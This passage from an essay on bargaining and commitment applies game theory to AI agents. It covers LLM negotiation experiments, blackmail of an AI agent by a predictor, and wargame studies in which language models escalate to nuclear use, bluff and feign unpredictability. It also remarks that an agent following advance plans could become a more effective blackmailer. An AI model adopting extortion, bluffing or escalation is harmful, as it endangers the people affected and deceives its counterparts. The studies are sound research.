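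Not knowing the other side's interests can help too, though perhaps for another reason. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011), a proposer offered one of two divisions, and both players got nothing if the responder rejected it. One division always paid the proposer more, but chance determined whether it paid the responder well or poorly. When it paid poorly, the proposer got €6 and the responder €1. Responders accepted this unfavorable division in 11 of 16 cases when the proposer knew the responder's payoff, and in 15 of 16 when the proposer couldn't know it.

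Proposers who chose not to find out did less well. Responders accepted the unfavorable division from 58% of them and from 40% of those who did find out, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In another version, half of all attempts to find out failed, so responders couldn't tell whether a proposer's ignorance was deliberate. They then accepted 68% of unfavorable offers from ignorant proposers and 40% from informed ones. A responder who cared only about money would have accepted every time. The ignorant proposers seem to have benefited because responders didn't blame them, whereas a player who can't see the other's demand benefits because it can't adapt to it.

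### Sending somebody less flexible

Schelling gives two reasons for sending an agent to negotiate. The agent may have instructions it can't change, as when a buyer's agent can't get new ones because the board isn't due to meet. Or the agent may have different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because giving in would damage its reputation in later cases.

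*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested delegation in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, even though they weren't using the delegate to commit themselves. When responders used a delegate and the delegation was unobserved, their share fell, because the delegate seemed more willing to accept a low offer. Delegation therefore doesn't automatically strengthen a responder's position, since the proposer must also believe that the delegate will refuse a low offer.

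The same concern applies to people who let a language model negotiate for them. If the other side expects the model to be accommodating, it can demand more. If the model's price limit can't be changed and the other side can check this, the person might do better than with a more flexible model. Experiments with models of different strengths have so far mostly found that the stronger model gets the better deal.

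### Language models of unequal strength

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an unusually realistic test because the agents traded real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents negotiated for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one run. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

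On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the price estimates may overstate Opus's advantage if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

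The gap is clearer in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 mini traded in a simulated supply chain and took turns in each role.

| | Seller earned | Buyer earned |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5 mini** | $931 | $562 |
| **GPT-5 mini sold to GPT-5.2** | $680 | $824 |

GPT-5.2 earned about $878 and GPT-5 mini about $621, averaged over the two roles. Their combined earnings were close to $1,500 in both cases, so the stronger model gained almost entirely at the weaker one's expense.

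Two other studies also suggest that more capable models bargain better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) compared six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers, whether they negotiated with each other or with DeepSeek-R1. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models bargained over the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. As a buyer, OpenAI's o3 kept 44% to 50% of this gap, depending on the price range, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% to 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger Google model, kept 42% to 48%.

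Part of the advantage may come from holding out. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, reaching an agreement took 4.1 to 4.7 rounds when GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro sold to Qwen3-Max, but only 2.2 to 2.4 rounds when Qwen was the seller. Qwen also earned less as a seller than the other two did. This looks more like Rubinstein's account than Schelling's, since the side prepared to wait gets the better price.

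### Which of Schelling's conditions were missing

The weaker models in these experiments did not have the kind of weakness that Schelling's argument requires, an inability to concede. Haiku often conceded too readily. It asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $35, while Opus asked $60 for the same stone and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. An opponent who knew it was dealing with Haiku would have had more reason to hold out for a low price.

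Anthropic didn't tell participants which model represented them, and its account of the experiment doesn't mention any way for the agents to identify each other's model. Participants didn't notice a difference afterwards. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run.

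Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from higher asking prices, and the rest could have been chance. The instructions were private and the agents could still compromise, so other agents had no reason to treat a tough opening offer as final. The results therefore may not show how an obstinate agent would do.

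The parties in *Project Deal* also lost little if they failed to agree. A seller kept the item and could try somebody else. The run that led to real trades had 186 deals and more than 500 listed items. In Schelling's example, the buyer had only one house in mind and the seller had only one interested buyer. When either side can easily trade elsewhere, a rigid demand is more likely to lose the deal than to win a better price.

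Haiku might have earned more for the bike if it had been unable to accept less than $60. The buyer's agent was willing to pay $65 when Opus was selling. If the agent had been able to confirm Haiku's limit and no other bike had been for sale, its best response would have been to pay $60, which is $22 more than Haiku earned by bargaining.

Even this assumes that the buyer's agent works out the consequences of Haiku's limit and acts on them, which language models don't always do. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals, because they often conceded without asking for something they valued in return. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreements, so an ambitious first demand may help a model even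 when it isn't binding.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. The models largely ignored these differences in their opening offers and tended to concede more when in the stronger position. OpenAI's o4-mini made its largest concessions as a buyer with good alternatives and little time pressure.

An opponent that ignores leverage may also ignore visible evidence that the other side can't concede, and then the side that can't concede loses the deal. Schelling's tactic should work better against a model that understands why the other side can't move and gives its best response. Stronger models could therefore become more vulnerable to it as they get better at reading an opponent's position. An experiment could test this by giving a weaker model a price limit it can't change and giving neither side anyone else to trade with.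 As in Poulsen and Roos's experiment, the stronger model would know about the restriction in half of the negotiations. If Schelling is right, the weaker model should earn more when the stronger model knows.

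## Deterrence and threats against an agent that always reconsiders

Schelling's house buyer did well because he couldn't give way, and an agent that makes or receives threats can benefit in a similar way. A threat is an announcement that one will harm another player unless that player complies. Deterrence uses a threat to stop somebody from acting, while blackmail uses one to make somebody pay. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, so the target has to judge whether the threatener would do it. A threat is credible if the target has good reason to believe it would be carried out. In game theory, this usually means that carrying it out would be the threatener's best response if the target didn't comply.

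### Two weaknesses

Suppose Ann owns a strip of land that Ben wants. He moves first:

- Ben stays off the land. Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 1.
- Ben moves in, and Ann then chooses:
  - She lets him stay. Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 3.
  - She fights him. Both get 0.

Ann threatens to fight if Ben moves in. If Ben believed her, he would stay off, because he gets 1 by staying off and 0 if they fight. But once he has moved in, Ann gets 0 by fighting and 1 by letting him stay, so if she recalculates then, she lets him stay. Ben can foresee this, so he moves in, and Ann gets 1 instead of the 3 she would have got if he had stayed off. To deter him, she would have to convince him that she was more than two-thirds likely to fight.

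Suppose instead that Ben wants money. He can plant a device in the fields that will burn both their crops at midnight unless Ann pays him 2. The payoffs are the same as before. Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 1 if he leaves her alone, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 3 if she pays, and both get 0 if she refuses. Once the device is in place, Ann does better by paying, so Ben plants it.

An agent that always reconsiders therefore can't get others to believe threats that would hurt it to carry out, and it gives in to their threats. Both weaknesses come from how it chooses at the end of the game tree. Fighting or refusing to pay would leave Ann worse off at that point, and would help her only if Ben expected it beforehand.

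Ben's threat works because the device acts on its own. If he had to light the fire himself at midnight, he would get 0 by doing it and 1 by going home. If he also reconsidered, he would go home, so Ann could ignore the threat. The danger comes from opponents who can bind themselves to carrying out a threat, or who don't mind being worse off for doing so.

### Blackmail by a predictor

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An AI agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code, which lets her predict perfectly what it will do. She has also written a virus that will crash the market a day after its release unless the agent first sends her $100 million. The crash would cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. She is very risk-averse, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

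A CDT agent pays because, by the time it decides, the virus is out and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. She would not release it if she knew the agent would refuse to pay, so policy selection, which means following the best plan chosen in advance, recommends refusing even after the virus is out.

This argument depends on the researcher acting on her prediction. Suppose there is a probability $d$ that she releases the virus against an agent that will refuse, out of error or spite. Refusing then costs $150d$ million dollars on average, compared with 100 million for an agent that always pays and always gets blackmailed. Refusing is better as long as $d$ is below 2/3. Against somebody who would release the virus regardless, the agent should pay, just as Ann should swerve when she faces Ben's automaton. (Surrogate goals,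 which come up later, are meant to limit the damage when somebody does carry out a threat.)

EDT agents are vulnerable to a different trick. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. She explains this rule in her message. Paying is then evidence that there is no scandal, so the EDT agent pays, even though paying can't affect whether a scandal has happened. Over both possibilities, it expects to lose about $100 million. An agent that refuses expects to lose only $0.6 million, the expected cost of the scandal itself.

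### When binding oneself comes too late

A CDT agent that expected the first kind of blackmail would protect itself by binding itself to refuse before anyone took its source code, because the researcher would then find that commitment in the code.

In "retro blackmail", the researcher already has the original code. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus, and she knows this. But she makes her prediction by studying the original code, and nothing the agent does now can affect that. The CDT agent therefore reasons as follows:

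- If the original code leads to an agent that binds itself, she won't release the virus, whatever the agent does now.
- If it leads to an agent that doesn't, she will release the virus, and the agent will then want to be able to pay.

So the agent doesn't bind itself. The researcher works this out from the code, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the agent were certain the virus was coming, it would even pay $49 million to stop somebody binding it to refuse, because being bound would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million.

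Soares and Fallenstein point out that adding policy selection to CDT doesn't solve this. A UDT agent also takes into account that the researcher is studying the same algorithm it is running, so it binds itself, and she leaves it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that an agent that reasons this way can resist extortion without binding itself, by refusing when the time comes.

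As in Slepnev's game, this works only if the other side understands how the agent reasons. An agent that follows the best advance plan can also make credible threats, even ones it would lose by carrying out, because it will carry them out if the plan requires it. That would protect Ann's land, but it could also make the agent a more effective blackmailer.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling suggested that those who can't commit themselves to carrying out a threat can instead make what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small territory, but it can more plausibly threaten to do something that might lead to war by accident, such as putting its forces on alert.

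Suppose the territory is worth 10 to each side, and a war would cost each of them 100. If the challenger occupies the territory, the defender orders an alert. The alert carries a 12% risk of war if the challenger stays and almost none if it leaves at once. By staying, the challenger expects

$$0.88 \times 10 - 0.12 \times 100 = -3.2,$$

so it leaves. Any risk above 1/11, or about 9%, would be enough. Starting a war on purpose would cost the defender 100. The alert gains it 10 if the challenger leaves and costs it 12 on average if the challenger stays, so it is worth ordering if the defender thinks the challenger is more than about 55% likely to leave.

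An agent that always reconsiders has trouble making even this threat. If the challenger stays, the alert has failed, and the defender would do better to call it off. The risk of war therefore has to be partly outside the defender's control, which may be harder to believe when a state has excellent control over its forces. The risk also has to be real, and it accumulates across crises. If each crisis had a 1% chance of war even when one side backed down promptly, the chance of war over ten crises would be almost 10%.

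### Seeming mad

A leader can also try to seem irrational. Richard Nixon called this his "madman theory", according to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons.

In October 1969, Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert that he expected Soviet intelligence to notice. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri concluded in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003) that the alert was dangerous and didn't get him the Soviet help he wanted. Roseanne McManus compared a larger set of leaders in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) and found that a reputation for madness made them worse at deterring challenges in general, although it might help during a crisis under some conditions.

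One likely reason is that a threat also contains a promise that the target will be safe if it complies. Suppose Ben thinks Ann is so mad that she is equally likely to fight him whether or not he moves onto the land. If she doesn't fight, he gets 3 for moving in and 1 for staying off, so he moves in however likely she is to fight. Her madness deters him only if he thinks staying off makes her less likely to fight.

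### Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that Ann doesn't need to seem mad. In his view, if it is rational for her to form an intention to fight because it will probably keep Ben away, then it is also rational to fight if he comes anyway. Suppose that without this intention Ben is certain to move in, and Ann gets 1. If a sincere intention deters him 80% of the time, she gets 3 when he stays away and 0 when he comes and she fights, so she expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

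The obvious objection is that in those other cases, Ann gives something up for a benefit that she can no longer get. Gauthier later narrowed his claim in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he held that a plan stays rational only while following it leaves the agent at least as well off as if she had never adopted it. Keeping a promise can pass this test, but fighting Ben doesn't, because Ann would have had 1 without the threat and now gets 0. Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier's 1994 work as a forerunner of policy selection, but on failed threats policy selection is closer to his 1984 view, because it evaluates a plan only by what it was worth in advance.

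The philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that a rational agent could form an intention it knew it would have no reason to carry out. In his toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers $1 million to anyone who, at midnight, sincerely intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness and no lasting harm. The winner receives the money in the morning and is then free not to drink. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for $1 million, but they know that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how they could sincerely intend to.

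Kavka had raised a similar problem about nuclear deterrence in 1978. He argued that a rational and decent leader who knows that retaliation would be pointless and wrong can't come to intend it just because the intention would be useful. If he is right, Ann would have to change what she will want once Ben moves in, or arrange for something other than her own judgment to decide.

### Where better reasoning helps

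Better reasoning is more clearly useful when nobody is reacting to it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, realized that a real attack would almost certainly be much larger, because a small one would provoke retaliation while doing little damage to Soviet nuclear forces. He correctly treated the alert as false.

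Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of alerts were real, that 1% of real attacks would involve so few missiles, and that half of false alarms would. The chance that this alert was real was then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.01}{0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.2\%.$$

The officer's skill at probability doesn't change how a faulty sensor behaves, so Good's theorem applies to him as it does to the photographer. Both countries also benefit when he judges correctly.

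Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI could analyze warning data faster and give leaders more time to decide, but could also produce false alarms. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin worry that AI will speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Faster analysis helps only if leaders use the time it saves to think, and they may feel unable to do so if the other side is also moving faster.

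The benefit of seeing through bluffs is less straightforward, because the other side chooses when to bluff. If Ann is bluffing, Ben gains 2 by realizing it and moving in. If she will fight, he gains 1 by realizing it and staying off, and she gains 3. But if she knows he can tell whether she is bluffing, she has no reason to bluff and more reason to bind herself to fighting.

### Simulated nuclear crises

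Researchers have begun to test how language models handle threats by having them play the leaders of rival states. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date. All five escalated, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (all since replaced by newer models) play two-player games as the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. One power had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the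 announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because Payne gave nuclear-level moves a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the model intended.

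Threats rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level moves, which included signals and threats as well as strikes. After a model used tactical weapons, the figure was lower (Payne gives it as 18% in one place and 14% in another). No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

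So, unlike Ann, these models did not give in to threats. But the scoring gave them little reason to, because conceding moved a side towards defeat. The scoring also rewarded using a nuclear weapon, because threats of a strategic strike gained their full value in territory only after somebody had used one.

GPT-5.2 had trouble making its threats believable. It made 241 conditional threats over the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, and often failed to back them up. In games without a deadline, Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing, kept escalating and won every time. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the results were very different. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

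| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it was behind and had no turns left to recover. In another, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude had read its opponent accurately in the longer games, but misread it when the deadline changed what GPT-5.2 would do.

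The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game. Payne told the models in one deadline scenario that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their regime. Either statement could encourage escalation even without a deadline.

Gemini came closest to the madman strategy. Its actions matched its announcements half the time, compared with more than 70% for the other two models, and it described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns. It won 4 of its 12 games against other models. This record is weak evidence against the strategy, because Gemini was also the least accurate forecaster, and Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable regardless of which model played that leader.

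Credible threats didn't reliably prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, each copy believed the other's threats, yet the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they had learned to expect restraint from each other and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use than Payne did. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend one of five actions in 76 crisis scenarios. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Part of the difference is that Payne's 95% is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike in up to 40 turns, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers.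 Their models also had no opponent. The models were inconsistent as well. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

The goals researchers give models may matter more than the models' own dispositions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis game in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They played only a few games of each version, and they accept that they can't rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), that models learn to escalate from training text full of coercion and deterrence theory. Both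 explanations could be true. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found that the escalation rate across eight models rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the scenario emphasized coercion. That emphasis could have both given the models a more aggressive goal and prompted them to draw on that kind of text.

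## Commitment devices: what they recover and what they require

An agent that always reconsiders loses because others can count on it to do whatever suits it at the time. A commitment device, such as Ben's missing steering wheel, prevents this by binding a player to a later action in a way that others can see and rely on. In Chicken, a driver who is first to make a binding choice to go straight gets a payoff of 4, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. Ann could have had the 4, even though she can see Ben, if she had thrown out her own wheel before he threw out his.

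### What a player gains by committing first

Commitment can make harmful information useful. In Osborne's game, Column gets 2 if nobody knows the state, and only 3ε if Row knows that Column has learned it. Suppose that before learning the state, Column publicly commits to playing the safe option L slightly more than half the time and taking the winning gamble otherwise. Row gets 2 from B when Column plays L and 0 when Column gambles, so it expects slightly more than 1 from B. T always gives it 1, so Row plays B. Column then averages almost 2.5, because it gets 2 when it plays L and 3 when it gambles, so the information is worth almost 0.5 to Column compared with nobody knowing the state.

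The reason is similar to the argument for Good's theorem. Column could bind itself to a plan that ignores the state, and Row would respond to that plan as if Column knew nothing. Learning the state gives Column more plans to choose from and takes none away, so it can't lower Column's best payoff from committing.

The firm that sees its rival's output can likewise get back to earning 16 by binding itself to its old output. It could do better by binding itself to produce 6 if its rival produces 3 and 12 otherwise. Producing 12 would push the price to zero, so the rival would earn 9 by complying and nothing by refusing. If the rival complied, the firm that bound itself would earn 18.

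von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved a general result about two-player games in which a leader commits to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and a follower then gives its best response. The leader gets at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the game in which both choose at the same time. (If exact ties in the payoffs leave the leader with a range of possible results, the comparison is between ranges. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) restates this version: the bottom of the leader's range is at least the lowest Nash payoff, and the top is at least the highest.)

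A small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows why it helps to commit to a mixed strategy. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, because U gives it 1 more than D in either column. The follower responds with L, and each gets 1. If the leader commits to D, the follower plays R and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing D just over half the time, the follower still prefers R, and the leader averages almost 2.5.

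The proof uses a similar adjustment. In a mixed equilibrium, the follower is indifferent between several options, and at least one of them gives the leader its equilibrium payoff or more. Barring ties, the leader can commit to its equilibrium strategy with the probabilities shifted slightly, so that the follower strictly prefers that option. In Chicken, suppose Ann commits to going straight 51% of the time. Ben then expects 1.98 from swerving and 1.96 from going straight, so he swerves. Ann averages 3.51, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium, though she would earn even more by committing to go straight every time.

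The result guarantees only that the leader won't lose by committing, and sometimes the leader gains nothing. When Bill and Rose exchange caps, Rose keeps hers whatever Bill commits to, so he can't get a payoff above 1 by going first. Most of the conclusions also fail with three or more players, as von Stengel and Zamir (2010) note in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*.

### What makes a commitment work

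According to Huck and Müller's summary in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Schelling held that a commitment must be irreversible and that the other side must reliably learn of it. The other side must also understand the commitment and learn of it in time to change course.

Capable agents may find it especially hard to bind themselves, because an agent that is good at escaping its obligations has to convince others that it can't escape this one. If the agent is software, its owner may also be able to replace it.

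Publishing a program makes a commitment visible only if others can confirm that it is the program that will run. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that source-code commitments are problematic when others can't inspect all of the code or when someone can modify it afterward. Even public code is useless as a threat if the other side can't work out what it will do.

Timing defeated the agent facing retro blackmail, and it would defeat the machine in the demand game if the human had already written 9.

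Failing any of these conditions can leave a player with a low payoff. If Ann removes her steering wheel and Ben doesn't notice, she can no longer swerve, and she gets 0 if he goes straight.

### When others see the commitment imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a tiny chance of misreading the leader's move removes the advantage of going first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs of Bagwell's example, with the leader's first:

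| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

When the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays C, because C gives it 1 more than S whatever the follower does. The follower matches it, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

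Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play S, it will treat any sign of C as a misreading and play S regardless. But then the leader can switch to C and get 6, so the leader can't be certain to play S in equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, the leader plays C, the follower plays C whatever it sees, and both get 4. The follower gets 2 more than it would if it read the move perfectly, much as Ann would gain from a painted windscreen.

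van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. With 1% noise, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. A sign of C is then equally likely to be a real C or a misread S, so the follower is indifferent and can respond to it with S about 49% of the time. At that rate, the leader is indifferent too, and it expects about 4.99. Its advantage shrinks as the noise grows, to about 4.88 at 10% and 4.5 at 25%, and beyond that this equilibrium no longer exists. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that with any number of players, at least one outcome of the game without noise nearly always survives approximately when the noise is small.

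Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium players will reach. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) analyzed many ways players might learn or evolve in the noisy game, and almost all of them allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. But people in a laboratory came close to the outcome in which the leader has one. Huck and Müller had 120 students play a similar game for five rounds, with 20 leaders at each of three noise levels. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders began by making the choice that pays off if the follower responds to it. By the fifth round, 19 did, and 18 of their followers responded as they had hoped. With 10% noise, the number of leaders making that choice rose from 7 to 14.

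A small cost of observing the leader's move may be a bigger obstacle to commitment than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a little to see the move, the players get the same payoffs as if it were invisible. A follower that is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay, and if the leader knows that nobody is looking, it has no reason to keep to its plan. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, so this is another loss from reasoning well, and here it falls on the leader. An agent that wants others to rely on its commitment should make it free to check or hard to avoid seeing.

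### Refusing unfair claims some of the time

In the demand game, the human must know the machine's response rule before she writes her number, but the machine doesn't need to move first. Suppose the machine always accepts a claim of 5 or less and writes the remainder for itself. If it foresees a claim of 9, it accepts with a probability just below 5/9, and otherwise writes a number that takes the total above 10, so that both get nothing. The human expects slightly less than 9 × 5/9 = 5 from claiming 9, so she does better to claim 5. The machine can deter any unfair claim $x$ by accepting it with a probability just below $5/x$, which is about 83% for a claim of 6 and 62.5% for a claim of 8.

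If the human claims 9 anyway, the machine gets 1 about five times in nine, or 0.56 on average, which is 0.44 less than if it always accepted. The human gets about 5 on average instead of 9, so together they lose about 4.4 of the 10 available. A machine that refused every unfair claim would lose the whole 1, and the pair would lose all 10.

Suppose a share $w$ of people claim 9 whatever the machine's policy is, perhaps because they haven't heard about it, while everyone else responds to the policy in their own interest. A machine that always accepts gets 1 from everybody. Refusing unfair claims some of the time earns it $5 - 4.44w$ on average, which is better than always accepting if $w$ is below 90%. Refusing every unfair claim earns $5 - 5w$, which is better only if $w$ is below 80%.

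This policy still has to be binding, because once the machine foresees a claim of 9, it would always prefer to accept. It is also harder to check than a flat refusal. A machine following the policy would accept five claims of 9 in a row about 5% of the time, so a few acceptances don't prove that it has abandoned the policy. To check, others would need either a longer record of its behavior, or access to its code and some assurance that its random numbers are really random.

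The method doesn't require the machine to demand a fair share. The machine could also refuse a claim of 5 often enough to make a claim of 1 the human's best response. If the human committed to a greedy demand at the same time, both would probably get nothing.

### Commitments that depend on the other side

In the exchange of caps, Bill wants to hand over his cap only if Rose hands over hers. He needs a conditional commitment, which is a binding promise or threat whose content depends on what others commit to or do. But if each promises to do what the other does, the promises don't determine what happens, since both could hand over their caps or both could keep them.

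In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed an approach called program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Bill might submit this one:

- If the other program's text is identical to mine, hand over the cap.
- Otherwise, keep it.

If Rose submits the same program, both hand over their caps and each gets 2. If she submits anything else, Bill's program keeps his cap and she gets at most 1. So neither can gain by changing programs, even though they play only once and care only about their own payoffs. Bill's program only compares text, so the two programs can't get stuck trying to predict each other.

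Comparing text is fragile, because an extra space in Rose's program would end cooperation. Bill's program could instead simulate Rose's and copy its move, but if hers did the same, each would simulate the other forever. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed solving this with a program that hands over the cap without simulating anything in a small fraction of cases, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs meet, they eventually reach a simulation that hands over the cap without simulating further. Each earlier simulation copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always keeps its cap, Bill's program would give his away only 5% of the time.

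Conditional commitments can support much more than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a "commitment folk theorem" in 2010. In a two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support any combination of payoffs the players could produce together, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can play the original game without one. In the exchange of caps, each player can guarantee itself 1, so the possible results include 2 each, as well as 2.5 for Bill and 1 for Rose. In the demand game, neither player can guarantee itself anything, so any division is possible. The theorem doesn't determine which result the players will reach, and a player with a choice of commitments will want the one that favors it.

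A player may also benefit when someone else can simulate it. *CoopEval* includes a trust game in which an investor has already given $1 to a business partner, whose business multiplies the money it receives by four. The investor decides whether to add another $4, and at the same time the partner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. Payoffs are listed with the investor's first.

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps everything |
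|---|---|---|
| **Investor adds $4** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor doesn't** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The partner always does better by keeping everything, so the investor doesn't add the $4, and each gets $4. Now suppose the investor can pay 10 cents to run an exact simulation of the partner and see what it will do. There is an equilibrium in which the partner shares 97.5% of the time. The investor runs the simulation in five out of eight cases and otherwise adds the $4 without checking. The investor averages $9.75 and the partner $10. (The partner can't share every time, because then the investor would never pay to check, and the partner would stop sharing. This is the same difficulty as in Bagwell's game. The equilibrium without trust also still exists.)

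The ability to predict cost the machine $4 in the demand game, but here it helps both sides. The partner wants to be trusted but can't prove that it will share, and the simulation provides the proof. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2023 that simulation can help both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated. They also found games in which it makes both worse off. The investor benefits less if the partner can toss a coin that the simulation can't predict. If simulation is free and the investor can see only the probability that the partner will share, the partner needs to share just over half the time to get the money. The partner then averages almost $15 and the investor just over $5.

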